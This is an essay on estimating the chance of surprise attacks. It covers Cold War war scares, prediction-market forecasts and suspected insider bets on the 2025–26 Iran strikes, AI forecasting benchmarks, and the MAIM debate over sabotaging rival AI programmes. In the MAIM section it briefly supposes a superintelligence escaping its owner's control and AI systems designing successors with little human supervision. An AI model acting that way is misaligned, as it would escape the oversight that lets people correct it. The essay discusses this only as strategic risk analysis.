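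The sceptics have the better case on whether war was imminent. The National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, but argues that the risk lay in miscalculation. According to a State Department historical note, it "remains unclear" whether Soviet commanders' reaction reflected a real belief that NATO might attack. The armed aircraft suggest that some of them thought an attack possible enough to prepare for. A real NATO alert in response would have given Soviet officers a much stronger warning sign to report.

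In two estimates in 1984, American intelligence agencies said that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They explained each odd Soviet action separately, and argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack because it had put only selected air units on higher alert. The board objected that the analysts had never specified what precautions they would expect from a frightened Soviet Union. In Bayesian terms, they had left out one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if the fear was real. Suppose they had begun with a 10 per cent chance that the fear was real, and thought such an alert 50 per cent likely if it was and 5 per cent likely if it was not. The alert alone would have raised their estimate to 53 per cent. Less extreme figures would still have given a probability too high to justify their certainty.

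The board also criticised the assumption that Soviet leaders must believe what Americans knew about their own peaceful intentions. It had information from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected in 1985, that the analysts of 1984 had mostly lacked. But anyone can write down the missing probability before the next exercise without such information.

### Exercises, leaks and deception

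An annual exercise is almost certain to take place even when no strike is planned, so its likelihood ratio as a warning sign cannot be much above 1. Only departures from the usual pattern are informative, such as the dummy warheads in 1983 or the Soviet bombers that practised against Chinese nuclear sites in 1969. A government can keep its rival's estimate low by changing its exercises little from year to year and announcing any changes.

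A suspicious reader can explain away this reassurance. The KGB catalogue says that NATO may keep units at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", and that museums may close under the pretext of repairs. Both are possible, but if an exercise counts as a sign of attack and the innocent explanation counts as cover, no observation can lower the estimate. An estimator can avoid this by writing down in advance what she would expect to see if the exercise were only an exercise, and lowering her estimate when she sees it.

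Deception mostly weakens the reassuring signs. Analyst D lowered the estimate from 25 to 14 per cent when no call-up was seen, because there was a 55 per cent chance of seeing one if an attack was coming. If the Soviet army could have hidden three in five of its call-ups, the chance of seeing none before an attack would rise from 45 to 78 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.87, and D should have lowered the estimate only to 22 per cent. A rival that knows which signs its opponent watches will hide those first, so it helps to keep the list secret and to include some signs that the rival cannot avoid producing.

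Leaks require a judgement about who wanted the news to spread. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked several foreign Communist parties how they would react to a nuclear attack on China, and Gerson thinks it almost certainly wanted the question to reach Beijing. Kissinger suspected that Moscow was also using Washington to give the impression that the Americans would accept an attack. A government planning a surprise attack has some reason to sound out other powers, but doing so risks warning its target, whereas a threat works only if the target hears of it. Such leaks are therefore better evidence that a government is applying pressure than that it is about to attack.

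In June 1969 Beijing publicly mentioned an American newspaper report of Soviet soundings about an attack on China's nuclear programme. On 27 August Richard Helms, the CIA's director, told the press that Moscow had been asking East European governments about such an attack, and more articles followed. Beijing began issuing orders for war preparations the same day, and told people in the major cities to dig air-raid shelters. Helms's statement was new evidence because it showed that American intelligence took the soundings seriously. But the later articles mostly repeated the same news, and an estimator in Beijing should have counted it once.

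Analyst E in Washington had taken Kosygin's visit as strong evidence against war, but Chinese leaders feared that Moscow would use the border talks it had proposed as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By October Mao and other leaders had left the capital because of this fear. Gerson finds little reliable evidence for it, but Israel and the United States did attack Iran in February 2026 during negotiations that the mediator still thought promising. An analyst in Tehran should therefore give new talks a likelihood ratio close to 1. A signed agreement would deserve a lower ratio, since in June 2026 the announcement of a deal stopped an American strike three hours before it was due.

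## Combining, scoring and acting on estimates

The six analysts in the CIA's 1969 exercise never had to agree on a number, but an official deciding what to do would have needed one. Their starting estimates of the chance of a Soviet attack were 0.20, 0.85, 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. The mean is 0.375 and the median is 0.30. Some forecasters prefer to average the log odds. They convert each probability to odds, take the logarithms, average them, and convert the result back to a probability, which here gives about 0.37.

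Most of the gap between the median and the other two figures comes from Analyst B, who said 0.85. Without B, the mean falls to 0.28 and the median to 0.25. How much weight B deserves depends on why B disagreed. If B misunderstood the question, which is possible because its wording varied, the median is safer. If B had read a report that the others had not, the median loses most of the information in that report.

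Averaging can also leave an estimate too close to the starting odds. Suppose two analysts both start from odds of 1 to 4, and each then learns something different that doubles the odds. Each now estimates 1 to 2, or 33 per cent, so any average of the two is also 33 per cent. But the two pieces of evidence together should raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. It is therefore better for analysts to share their evidence before they pool their estimates, and to use averaging only for the disagreement that remains.

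### Scoring

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent can expect the best score by saying 30 per cent. The table shows the scores of Fisk's six analysts for September 1969, when no attack came, and what they would have scored if one had.

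| Forecast | Score with no attack | Score if there had been an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, average of their scores | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Mean (0.375) | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Average of log odds (0.37) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Median (0.30) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The mean beats the average analyst by 0.05 in both columns. It always does better when analysts disagree, because the gap equals the variance of their estimates. The median may not. It did best in 1969 because it was the lowest of the pooled estimates and no attack occurred. If there had been an attack, it would have done worst.

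One case therefore gives very little evidence of who is skilled. Suppose the real chance is 30 per cent on each of many similar questions, and one forecaster always says 30 while another always says 10. On any single question there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing happens, and then the worse forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. The better forecaster gains 0.04 per question on average, but it takes about 80 unrelated questions to distinguish that lead from luck, and there will never be 80 comparable surprise attacks to score. The American government funded a forecasting tournament, begun in 2010, that was large enough for such a test. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that it had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions.

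Rare events also make it hard to tell forecasters apart by their scores. If attacks follow 2 per cent of crises, a forecaster who always says zero scores 0.0200, and one who correctly says 2 per cent scores 0.0196, although only the second would give a government a reason to protect itself.

### What forecasters said about Iran

Before the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, thousands of people bet on whether they would happen, most of them on Polymarket. The website sells contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs, so a price of 53 cents implies a chance of about 53 per cent. The figures below come from Investing.com's *Betting market sees over 50% chance of Israel military action against Iran* (2025), Pringle (2025) in Fortune, MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* and bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran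 in 24 hours* (2026). *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a study of suspicious bets by Mitts and Ofir (2026), supplies the last row.

| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran before July | 53% | Yes, on 13 June | 0.22 |
| 20 June 2025 | US acts against Iran by July (figure from Goldman Sachs) | 65% | Yes, on 22 June | 0.12 |
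| 18 February 2026 | US strikes Iran by 31 March | 60% | Yes, on 28 February | 0.16 |
| 23 February 2026 | US strikes Iran by 27 February | 13% | No | 0.02 |
| 71 minutes before news of the February attack | US strikes Iran by 28 February | 17% | Yes | 0.69 |

At the start of 11 June 2025, the price was only 25 per cent. It rose after the State Department said it was preparing to evacuate part of its embassy in Iraq. An analyst in Tehran who had already raised her estimate because of the evacuation should not have raised it again in response to the price rise.

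In February 2026 the traders were much better at judging whether an attack would come than when. A 60 per cent chance over the 41 days to 31 March is about 2.2 per cent a day if the risk is constant. On 23 February the price for an attack that same day was 2 per cent, so traders seem to have spread the risk almost evenly over the period. bne IntelliNews accurately reported that day that they thought a strike within 24 hours very unlikely. Just before the attack, with no more than about a day left on the contract, the price was 17 per cent, which was nearly eight times the even daily rate but still low.

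The table probably makes the traders look more accurate than they were, because news outlets mostly report these prices when they are rising. It leaves out the quiet months in which traders may have feared an attack that never came. It also leaves out an energy expert's forecast of 75 per cent on 1 February, reported in *Top energy expert says probability the U.S. will attack Iran soon is 75%* (Ma, 2026). Nobody can score that forecast because "soon" has no date. The Metaculus question *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?* set a deadline, and its 402 forecasters also recorded their evidence. For example, they thought the end of the nuclear talks without a deal on 26 February raised the risk, and regional governments' opposition to the use of their airspace lowered it.

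### Bets on secret plans

People who knew the plans may have placed some of the late bets. Mitts and Ofir found that six newly created Polymarket accounts earned about $1.2 million on the February attack, and that one of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke. The Jerusalem Post summarises a Financial Times investigation that identified 12 suspicious accounts, which made a profit of around $330,000 on about $67,000. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) cites an analytics firm that found a 98 per cent win rate among accounts it suspected.

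In April, American prosecutors brought their first criminal charges over prediction-market bets, against a soldier who had helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, according to NPR's *U.S. soldier charged with suspected Polymarket insider trading over Maduro raid* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Israel had charged two people in February over bets on military operations in Iran.

The statistical evidence of insider betting is suggestive but easy to overrate. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every market that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less won 14 per cent of the time overall, but 52 per cent of the time in markets on military matters. If the prices were right, at most 35 per cent should have won. The Collective accepts that chance or bad pricing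 could also produce this result. The bets are also not independent. Nineteen of them, worth $164,292, concerned the single American strike of June 2025, so one event that surprised the public can add many wins at once.

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets and flagged 210,718 pairings of an account with a market as possible insider trading. These pairings won 69.9 per cent of the time, but profitability was one of the five screening criteria, which partly explains the high win rate. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some pairings may be unlikely coincidences and that some winning bets may have been hedges against losses elsewhere. Some insiders probably did trade, given the criminal charges and the timing of the bets, but the total is uncertain.

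A sudden large bet on a low-priced contract is a new kind of warning sign for a government that fears an attack. In October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned Pentagon staff from betting with nonpublic information and warned that "our enemies watch movements in these markets", according to CBS News' *Hegseth bans DoD personnel from using nonpublic info to bet*. If staff obey, the absence of such bets will be less reassuring than before. The sign is also cheap to fake. Bloomberg's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) found that small bettors dominated the largest contract before the killing of Ali Khamenei, so a government might move a price for less than the cost of one missile, to frighten or lull a rival.

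### AI systems as forecasters

An estimator can now ask an AI system for a second opinion at almost no cost. The main test of such systems against people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, which compares them with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

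Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so newer AI systems are being compared with an old human benchmark. This is a fair objection to the word "parity", but the systems have still improved. A finding in Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) matters more to an estimator. ForecastBench gives each system the current market price along with the question. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by 11 August, none reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Where a liquid market exists, an estimator may do as well by copying the price. AI systems are most useful for questions that have no market, but their record on those questions is harder to check.

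General scores may also hide failures in places where warning is scarce. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether models could predict the escalation of conflicts. In 210 cases from seven countries that receive little news coverage, such as Burkina Faso and Myanmar, a version of Meta's Llama predicted escalation every time and was right in about a quarter of cases. If each prediction is treated as a 100 per cent forecast, its Brier score would be about 0.75, whereas always forecasting 25 per cent would have scored 0.19. Llama is no longer a leading model, and better systems may avoid this error, but an estimator should check that a system sometimes predicts no escalation before she treats its predictions of escalation as warnings.

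Past crises make poor tests of AI forecasting because a model may have read how they ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this by testing models on the first days of the 2026 Iran war, which began after the models' training data stopped. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only the news available at each, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. Some models anticipated escalation before the fighting started. The models at first expected the war to end quickly, and they reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about the political signals of several governments at once. If that pattern holds, AI systems should be more useful for estimating how fast a rival can build interceptors or repair a plant than for judging whether its leaders mean what they say.

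### Forecasts that nobody can test

James Fearon doubts that even a much more capable AI would solve the main problem. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that military planners usually want predictions of events for which there can be no real test data, which makes it very hard to tell whether a new forecast is better than the old one or badly misleading. A nuclear first strike is the extreme example, because it has not happened and so neither a person nor a machine can show a good record of predicting it.

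Some parts of an estimate of whether a rival will strike concern events that happen often, such as governments threatening attacks, holding exercises, recalling reservists, evacuating embassies, breaking ceasefires and rebuilding damaged factories. An analyst can forecast hundreds of these events, score herself, and correct her habits. If events she calls 30 per cent likely happen only 15 per cent of the time, she has good reason to lower the 30 per cent chance she gave that the rival has an active plan. She can also check her likelihood ratios by counting how often a supposed warning sign appears in months when no attack follows.

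This answers only part of Fearon's objection. Practice on ceasefires and embassy closures does not show how a leader who expects to lose a city in retaliation will behave. It also does not test how the parts of an estimate fit together. If three parts are each accurate to within a fifth and the fourth could be wrong by a factor of five, the product could be wrong by more than a factor of five. The analyst should therefore say which part she could not test and give it the widest range.

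### Choosing precautions

An uncertain estimate can still be good enough to act on. Suppose a government could spread its aircraft over more airfields for a month at a cost of $50 million. A surprise attack would destroy $5 billion worth of aircraft and equipment, and dispersal would save 60 per cent of it, or $3 billion. Dispersal is worth the cost if the chance of an attack that month is above 50 / 3,000, or 1.7 per cent. In February 2026 the traders could not predict the day of the attack, but this hardly mattered for such a decision, because their price implied a 60 per cent chance of an attack in the next six weeks, far above any such threshold.

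The calculation changes if the precaution frightens the rival. If the chance of an attack is 5 per cent without dispersal, the expected loss is $250 million. With dispersal, the government pays $50 million and would still lose $2 billion in an attack, so dispersal is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of an attack above 10 per cent. If the chance without dispersal is only 2 per cent, a rise to 2.5 per cent cancels the benefit, so it matters more that precautions look harmless when the danger is small.

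Governments should therefore start with measures that protect their forces and also reduce the rival's fear:

1. Disperse forces routinely, in quiet years, so that in a crisis the rival does not see the sudden rush of aircraft that worried Dulles in 1958.
2. Keep a reserve whose existence the rival knows about but whose location it does not. The rival can then see that the government has less need to strike first.
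3. Give notice of exercises, including their size and any new features, which costs little.
4. Maintain a hotline, a direct link between leaders such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It can explain a stray aircraft or a false alarm within minutes.

Moving bombers closer to the rival or giving local commanders advance authority to fire may also make a disarming strike harder. But these steps give the rival less time to decide whether an attack has begun, so a government should keep them for when its estimate of the chance of a strike is already high. Hotlines and advance notice will not do much about a preventive motive.

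Officials choosing among these measures should receive the estimate as a range, along with the evidence that would change it. For the question about Israel and Iran's nuclear sites, a useful version would be: "About 28 per cent before 1 March 2027, and plausibly anywhere from 15 to 45. Clear American support for an attack would raise it to about 70, and a clear refusal would lower it to about 10." If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2 per cent, the officials can stop arguing about the range and take it. If evacuating a city is worthwhile only above 40 per cent, the range includes the threshold, and they would do best to spend the next week finding out what Washington has decided.

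### When the estimate becomes a reason to strike

The same estimate that justifies dispersing aircraft can lead a government to attack first. *The Israel-Iran Conflict*, from the German Marshall Fund, attributes Israel's strikes in June 2025 to intelligence suggesting that Iranian scientists had begun to weaponise nuclear material. Three months earlier, American agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a weapon. Both assessments could have been right, since scientists may do preparatory work before their leaders decide to build a weapon. But the strikes made it impossible to score Israel's forecast, because nobody can now observe what Iran would have done without them. A government that only disperses its aircraft will usually find out whether the attack was coming.

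Suppose the six estimates of 1969 had come from analysts in Beijing, and China's strike threshold was one third. The mean, 0.375, would have favoured striking, and the median, 0.30, would have favoured waiting. No Soviet attack came that month, yet China could have struck first because of its choice between two reasonable averages, or because of one analyst's estimate of 0.85.

Estimates also contain random errors, so a government that strikes on a high one may be acting on a mistake. Suppose the real chance of being attacked stays at 1 per cent a month, but in one month out of ten, misleading reports push the estimate above 30 per cent. A government that strikes whenever the estimate passes 30 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of starting a war within two years. If it waited, its chance of being attacked in that time would be about 21 per cent. If it dispersed its aircraft at each false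 alarm instead, it would lose some money but could bring them back.

Precautions also weaken the case for striking, because dispersal that halves a state's loss from being struck first doubles its own strike threshold. Leaders who hear an alarming estimate should ask how precautions would change it before planning a strike.

The analyst can encourage this by giving a separate probability of war for each course open to her government: doing nothing, dispersing, offering talks, and attacking. If it attacks, the chance of war is close to 100 per cent, which is easy to forget when a briefing covers only the rival's intentions. She should also have nothing to gain from any particular answer. In a memorandum quoted in the Associated Press' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet*, Hegseth warns that an analyst "with a position on an outcome has an interest in that outcome".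 He meant a financial interest, but an official who has staked a career on the rival's hostility has an interest too.

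## How a technology race differs: attacks on a rival's AI programme

An analyst in Washington or Beijing can follow most of the same steps to estimate the chance that the other country will attack her country's AI programme. But she cannot use the starting rate of 36 per cent, because it comes from nuclear programmes and nobody has a comparable list for AI. She also has to rework the estimates of damage and setback, since much of an AI programme is software.

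A forecast that includes sabotage of computer systems might be impossible to score, because the sabotage may look like a fault and the victim may keep quiet about it. A question with a checkable answer is "Will American or Chinese forces physically damage a data centre or chip factory on the other country's territory before 1 January 2032?" This wording leaves out Taiwan, whose chip factories could be damaged in a war over the island that had little to do with AI. A forecaster can ask separately about sabotage that either government publicly blames on the other.

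### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival lasting dominance. They reasoned that a superintelligence might let its owner invent weapons fast enough to disarm every other state, or might escape its owner's control and endanger everyone. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first.

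The threatened responses escalate in steps. A state might begin with covert operations that degrade training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. If these failed, it could physically damage data centres and other infrastructure. Each step is supposed to show the rival that worse will follow, and to leave time for talks.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states could carry out a threat to attack a rival's AI programme. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on its models.

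They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors without people. A small lead could then grow very quickly, and people would be supervising the systems least at the time of greatest risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage "preemption", but it would mostly be preventive. In September 2025 they compared it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison now looks much weaker, because the strikes in June 2025 delayed the programme by only about six months and a larger war followed. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Its experience does show that states will attack programmes they fear, but it is poor evidence that such attacks can be part of a stable arrangement.

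### What the critics say

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, were among the first to criticise the proposal. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could measure a rival's progress well enough to justify a war, because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could create a hair-trigger balance.

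An attacker may need to hit only a few sites to stop a single training run, but perhaps hundreds to stop a whole national industry. Suppose a project needs a fixed amount of computing and has T months left when a strike destroys a share k of its chips. The remaining work then takes T / (1 − k) months, so the setback is T × k / (1 − k). With six months left, destroying half the chips adds six months, and destroying nine-tenths adds 54. With one month left, the same strikes add one month and nine months respectively. The actual setback would be shorter, because the government could take over commercial data centres or buy new chips. An attacker therefore gains more time by striking early, but it has to act on weaker evidence of the danger.

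The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would last. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Nobody can test either view in advance. If Abecassis is right, a frightened rival would have to strike before the recursion starts, so the danger of a strike would come earlier.

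Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because stopping loses the programme just as sabotage would. Suppose finishing is worth 10 units, losing the programme is worth zero, and sabotage would succeed with probability s. Carrying on is then worth 10 × (1 − s), which is more than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat may instead push a rival towards a less alarming method. If a slower project that nobody would attack is worth 6 units, the rival should choose it once s passes 40 per cent. Their answer holds as long as such a project exists and outsiders can tell it apart from the dangerous kind.

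Other critics have compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, notes that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAD is the wrong test, because their scheme depends on disrupting a project early, not on retaliation. They also defend vague red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. However, everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas a recursion could begin inside a company's computers without outsiders knowing.

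Hendrycks and Khoja's best point is that the race itself creates most of these dangers. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had written down a doctrine of sabotage. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The remaining disagreement is over whether announcing the threat reduces or increases the danger. Clear steps and regular talks could prevent a misreading, but announcing a plan to attack also gives the other side a reason to think an attack more likely, and mutual fear can amplify a small increase in that estimate.

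### Comparing a bomb programme with an AI programme

| | Nuclear weapons programme | Leading AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| What a strike can destroy | Reactors, enrichment plants, bomb material | Data centres, power supplies, chip factories |
| What is likely to survive | Knowledge, hidden equipment | Knowledge, and copies of models and code |
| Can a rival copy the result? | Designs yes, but it still needs the material | Yes, if it steals the model and has suitable chips |
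| Who owns the target | Usually the state | Mostly private companies |
| Visible finish line | Enough material for a bomb, or a test | None that everyone accepts |
| How the victim can retaliate | Countries attacked so far had no nuclear weapons | The United States and China both have them |
| Options short of war | Sanctions, inspections, sabotage, a treaty | Export controls, theft, sabotage, catching up, a deal |

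Bombing a reactor destroys it, although the country keeps its engineers. An AI company may still have its most valuable product after its data centre is bombed, because the trained model is a file and the company can keep copies elsewhere. The attack would reduce the computing power available to run the model and train the next one, so it could slow an AI programme but could hardly return it to an earlier stage.

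Copying also gives a lagging state a better option than bombing. Stealing the leader's model may let it catch up, whereas a strike leaves both sides worse off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The prospect of theft should make the laggard less likely to attack, but it may make the leader more likely to, for fear of losing its advantage.

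Private ownership of AI models confuses both sides. Private firms developed more than 90 per cent of the leading models in 2025, according to Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, a newspaper summary of an analysis in The National Interest. An American official might know that a company's new model has no military customer and assume that Beijing knows it too. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. The Pentagon has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million, which makes it more reasonable to see company models that way. The analyst should therefore include company announcements among the signs that could frighten the rival, although her government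 does not write them.

The date of an attack is hard to predict because an AI race has no finish line. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage, and puts the American lead over China at only two to three months. A narrow gap can reassure a laggard that hopes to catch up, but not one that expects recursive self-improvement to turn three months into an unbeatable lead.

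Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will misjudge each other, and that a fast and transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Fearon's bargaining model supports the second view on preventive war, since a rising state can offer its rival enough concessions to prevent an attack when power shifts slowly, but not when it shifts suddenly. A shorter race also leaves fewer years in which something can go wrong, however, so neither effect alone settles the question.

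The largest difference from Osirak is the risk of retaliation. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland. In the earlier survey, rivals considered attacking three nuclear-armed states, but none carried out the attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that a government might still strike if it hoped that a limited attack with conventional weapons or computer code would lead only to a limited war, and preferred that risk to permanent insecurity. An attack is more tempting when it looks less destructive.

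They also identify three conditions under which a country could race for superintelligence without inviting an attack. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might believe they could win. A project that large is unlikely to stay secret. An official who argues that America must race because the winner will dominate the world should expect Beijing to draw the same conclusion about an American project.

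### Who is more likely to attack

Most writing about MAIM is about the laggard attacking the leader. Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered more possibilities in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, and used them to assess three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead to such a war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They kept both conclusions in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

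Fearon's model gives one reason why the leader might be more dangerous. As before, the two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's unit at 0.9. This time each would lose 5 units in a war, because both have powerful weapons. The laggard has an even chance of winning a war today and a 20 per cent chance if its rival gets AGI. Attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 to the laggard, while waiting is worth up to 1, so it waits however soon it expects its rival to get AGI. A leader that already has AGI might have an 80 per cent chance of winning, falling to 50 per cent when its rival catches up. Attacking is worth 3 to the leader. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − h), where h is the chance that the rival catches up next year, so the leader attacks if h is above 26 per cent.

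If the war costs only 1 unit, the laggard may attack when h is above 22 per cent and the leader when h is above 11 per cent. The leader has the lower threshold in both cases because it expects to win most of the stake by fighting, so a year of concessions adds little. These numbers depend on the disputed assumption that an AGI monopoly makes victory much more likely. If AGI spreads slowly through an economy, or if nuclear deterrence still works after AGI, the leader gains much less from attacking.

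A lagging country's weakness may therefore not make it safe. Its analysts should watch for signs that the leading country's government fears losing its monopoly, such as alarm over stolen models or a sudden tightening of export controls. Both also appear when no attack is planned, so their likelihood ratios are modest.

### A chain of three probabilities

Without a base rate, the analyst can estimate the chance of an attack by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it requires. A laggard would attack only if its leaders thought that its rival was close to a decisive lead, thought that a strike would work, and preferred a strike to the alternatives. Suppose the analyst gives these conditions probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the period to 2032, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of an attack is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent. The second column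 gives invented figures for a leader that attacks to keep its monopoly.

| Condition | Laggard attacks to stop a monopoly | Leader attacks to keep one |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders think a decisive lead is near, or think they have one that will soon end | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| They think a strike would work | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| They prefer it to the alternatives | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Chance of an attack | 0.4% | 0.6% |

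A monopoly may never arise, so she gives that condition a probability of only 0.1. If one does arise, she puts the chance that the leader attacks at 6 per cent, against 2 per cent for a laggard that thinks a decisive lead is near. Both figures are guesses, but the example agrees with Burdette and Demelash's ordering and keeps the total small.

The record of the three nuclear-armed targets gives a rough check on the table's figure of 0.4 per cent. With the convention of adding half a case, it implies a 12.5 per cent chance of attack once a rival seriously considers one. If a laggard considers an attack only when it fears a decisive lead and thinks a strike would work, the chance of reaching that stage is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 per cent, close to the table's figure. This agreement is only weak support, because the 12.5 per cent comes mostly from the convention.

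Doubling any of the three probabilities doubles the answer, so which one deserves the most work depends on how uncertain each is and how fast it could change. It is hard to justify putting a laggard's confidence in a strike much above 0.4 when there are hundreds of dispersed sites, and 0.4 would raise the total only to 0.8 per cent. Its leaders' belief in a decisive lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, which would put the total between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent. A single startling demonstration might move that belief across much of its range in a month.

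That belief also affects the other two probabilities. Leaders who think that losing the race would end their state will accept a less promising strike and a worse war. Suppose the 0.2 consists of a 0.15 chance that they think a decisive lead is near but survivable, and a 0.05 chance that they think it would be fatal. If they would choose a strike 2 per cent of the time in the first situation and 34 per cent in the second, the weighted average is the 10 per cent in the table. If new evidence reverses the two chances, to 0.05 and 0.15, their total is still 0.2, but the chance of an attack rises from 0.4 per cent to about 1 per cent. The analyst should therefore ask whether the rival's leaders expect to lose and what they think would happen to them if they did.

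Exercises give some support for treating belief in a first-mover advantage as central. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an "AGI". Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response need not be a strike, but less deliberation would leave less time to find a mistake.

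In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, players who represent governments that have fallen behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers have become more concerned about this. RAND has built another game, Breakwater, to study the subject directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that players' choices should help to show when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or force, how their beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the risks they take, and what keeps the competition stable. RAND rightly treats the results of the early plays as observations and hypotheses. As with the laboratory games, the share of plays that end in an attack would be a bad estimate of the chance that a real government would attack.

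Burdette and Demelash's work poses a dilemma, according to the newsletter Import AI. If belief in powerful AI makes war likelier, then explaining its power to officials may increase the danger, but keeping them ignorant leaves them unprepared. A partial answer is to also tell officials about the limits of a strike, since a decision to attack depends on believing both that AI is powerful and that a strike would work.

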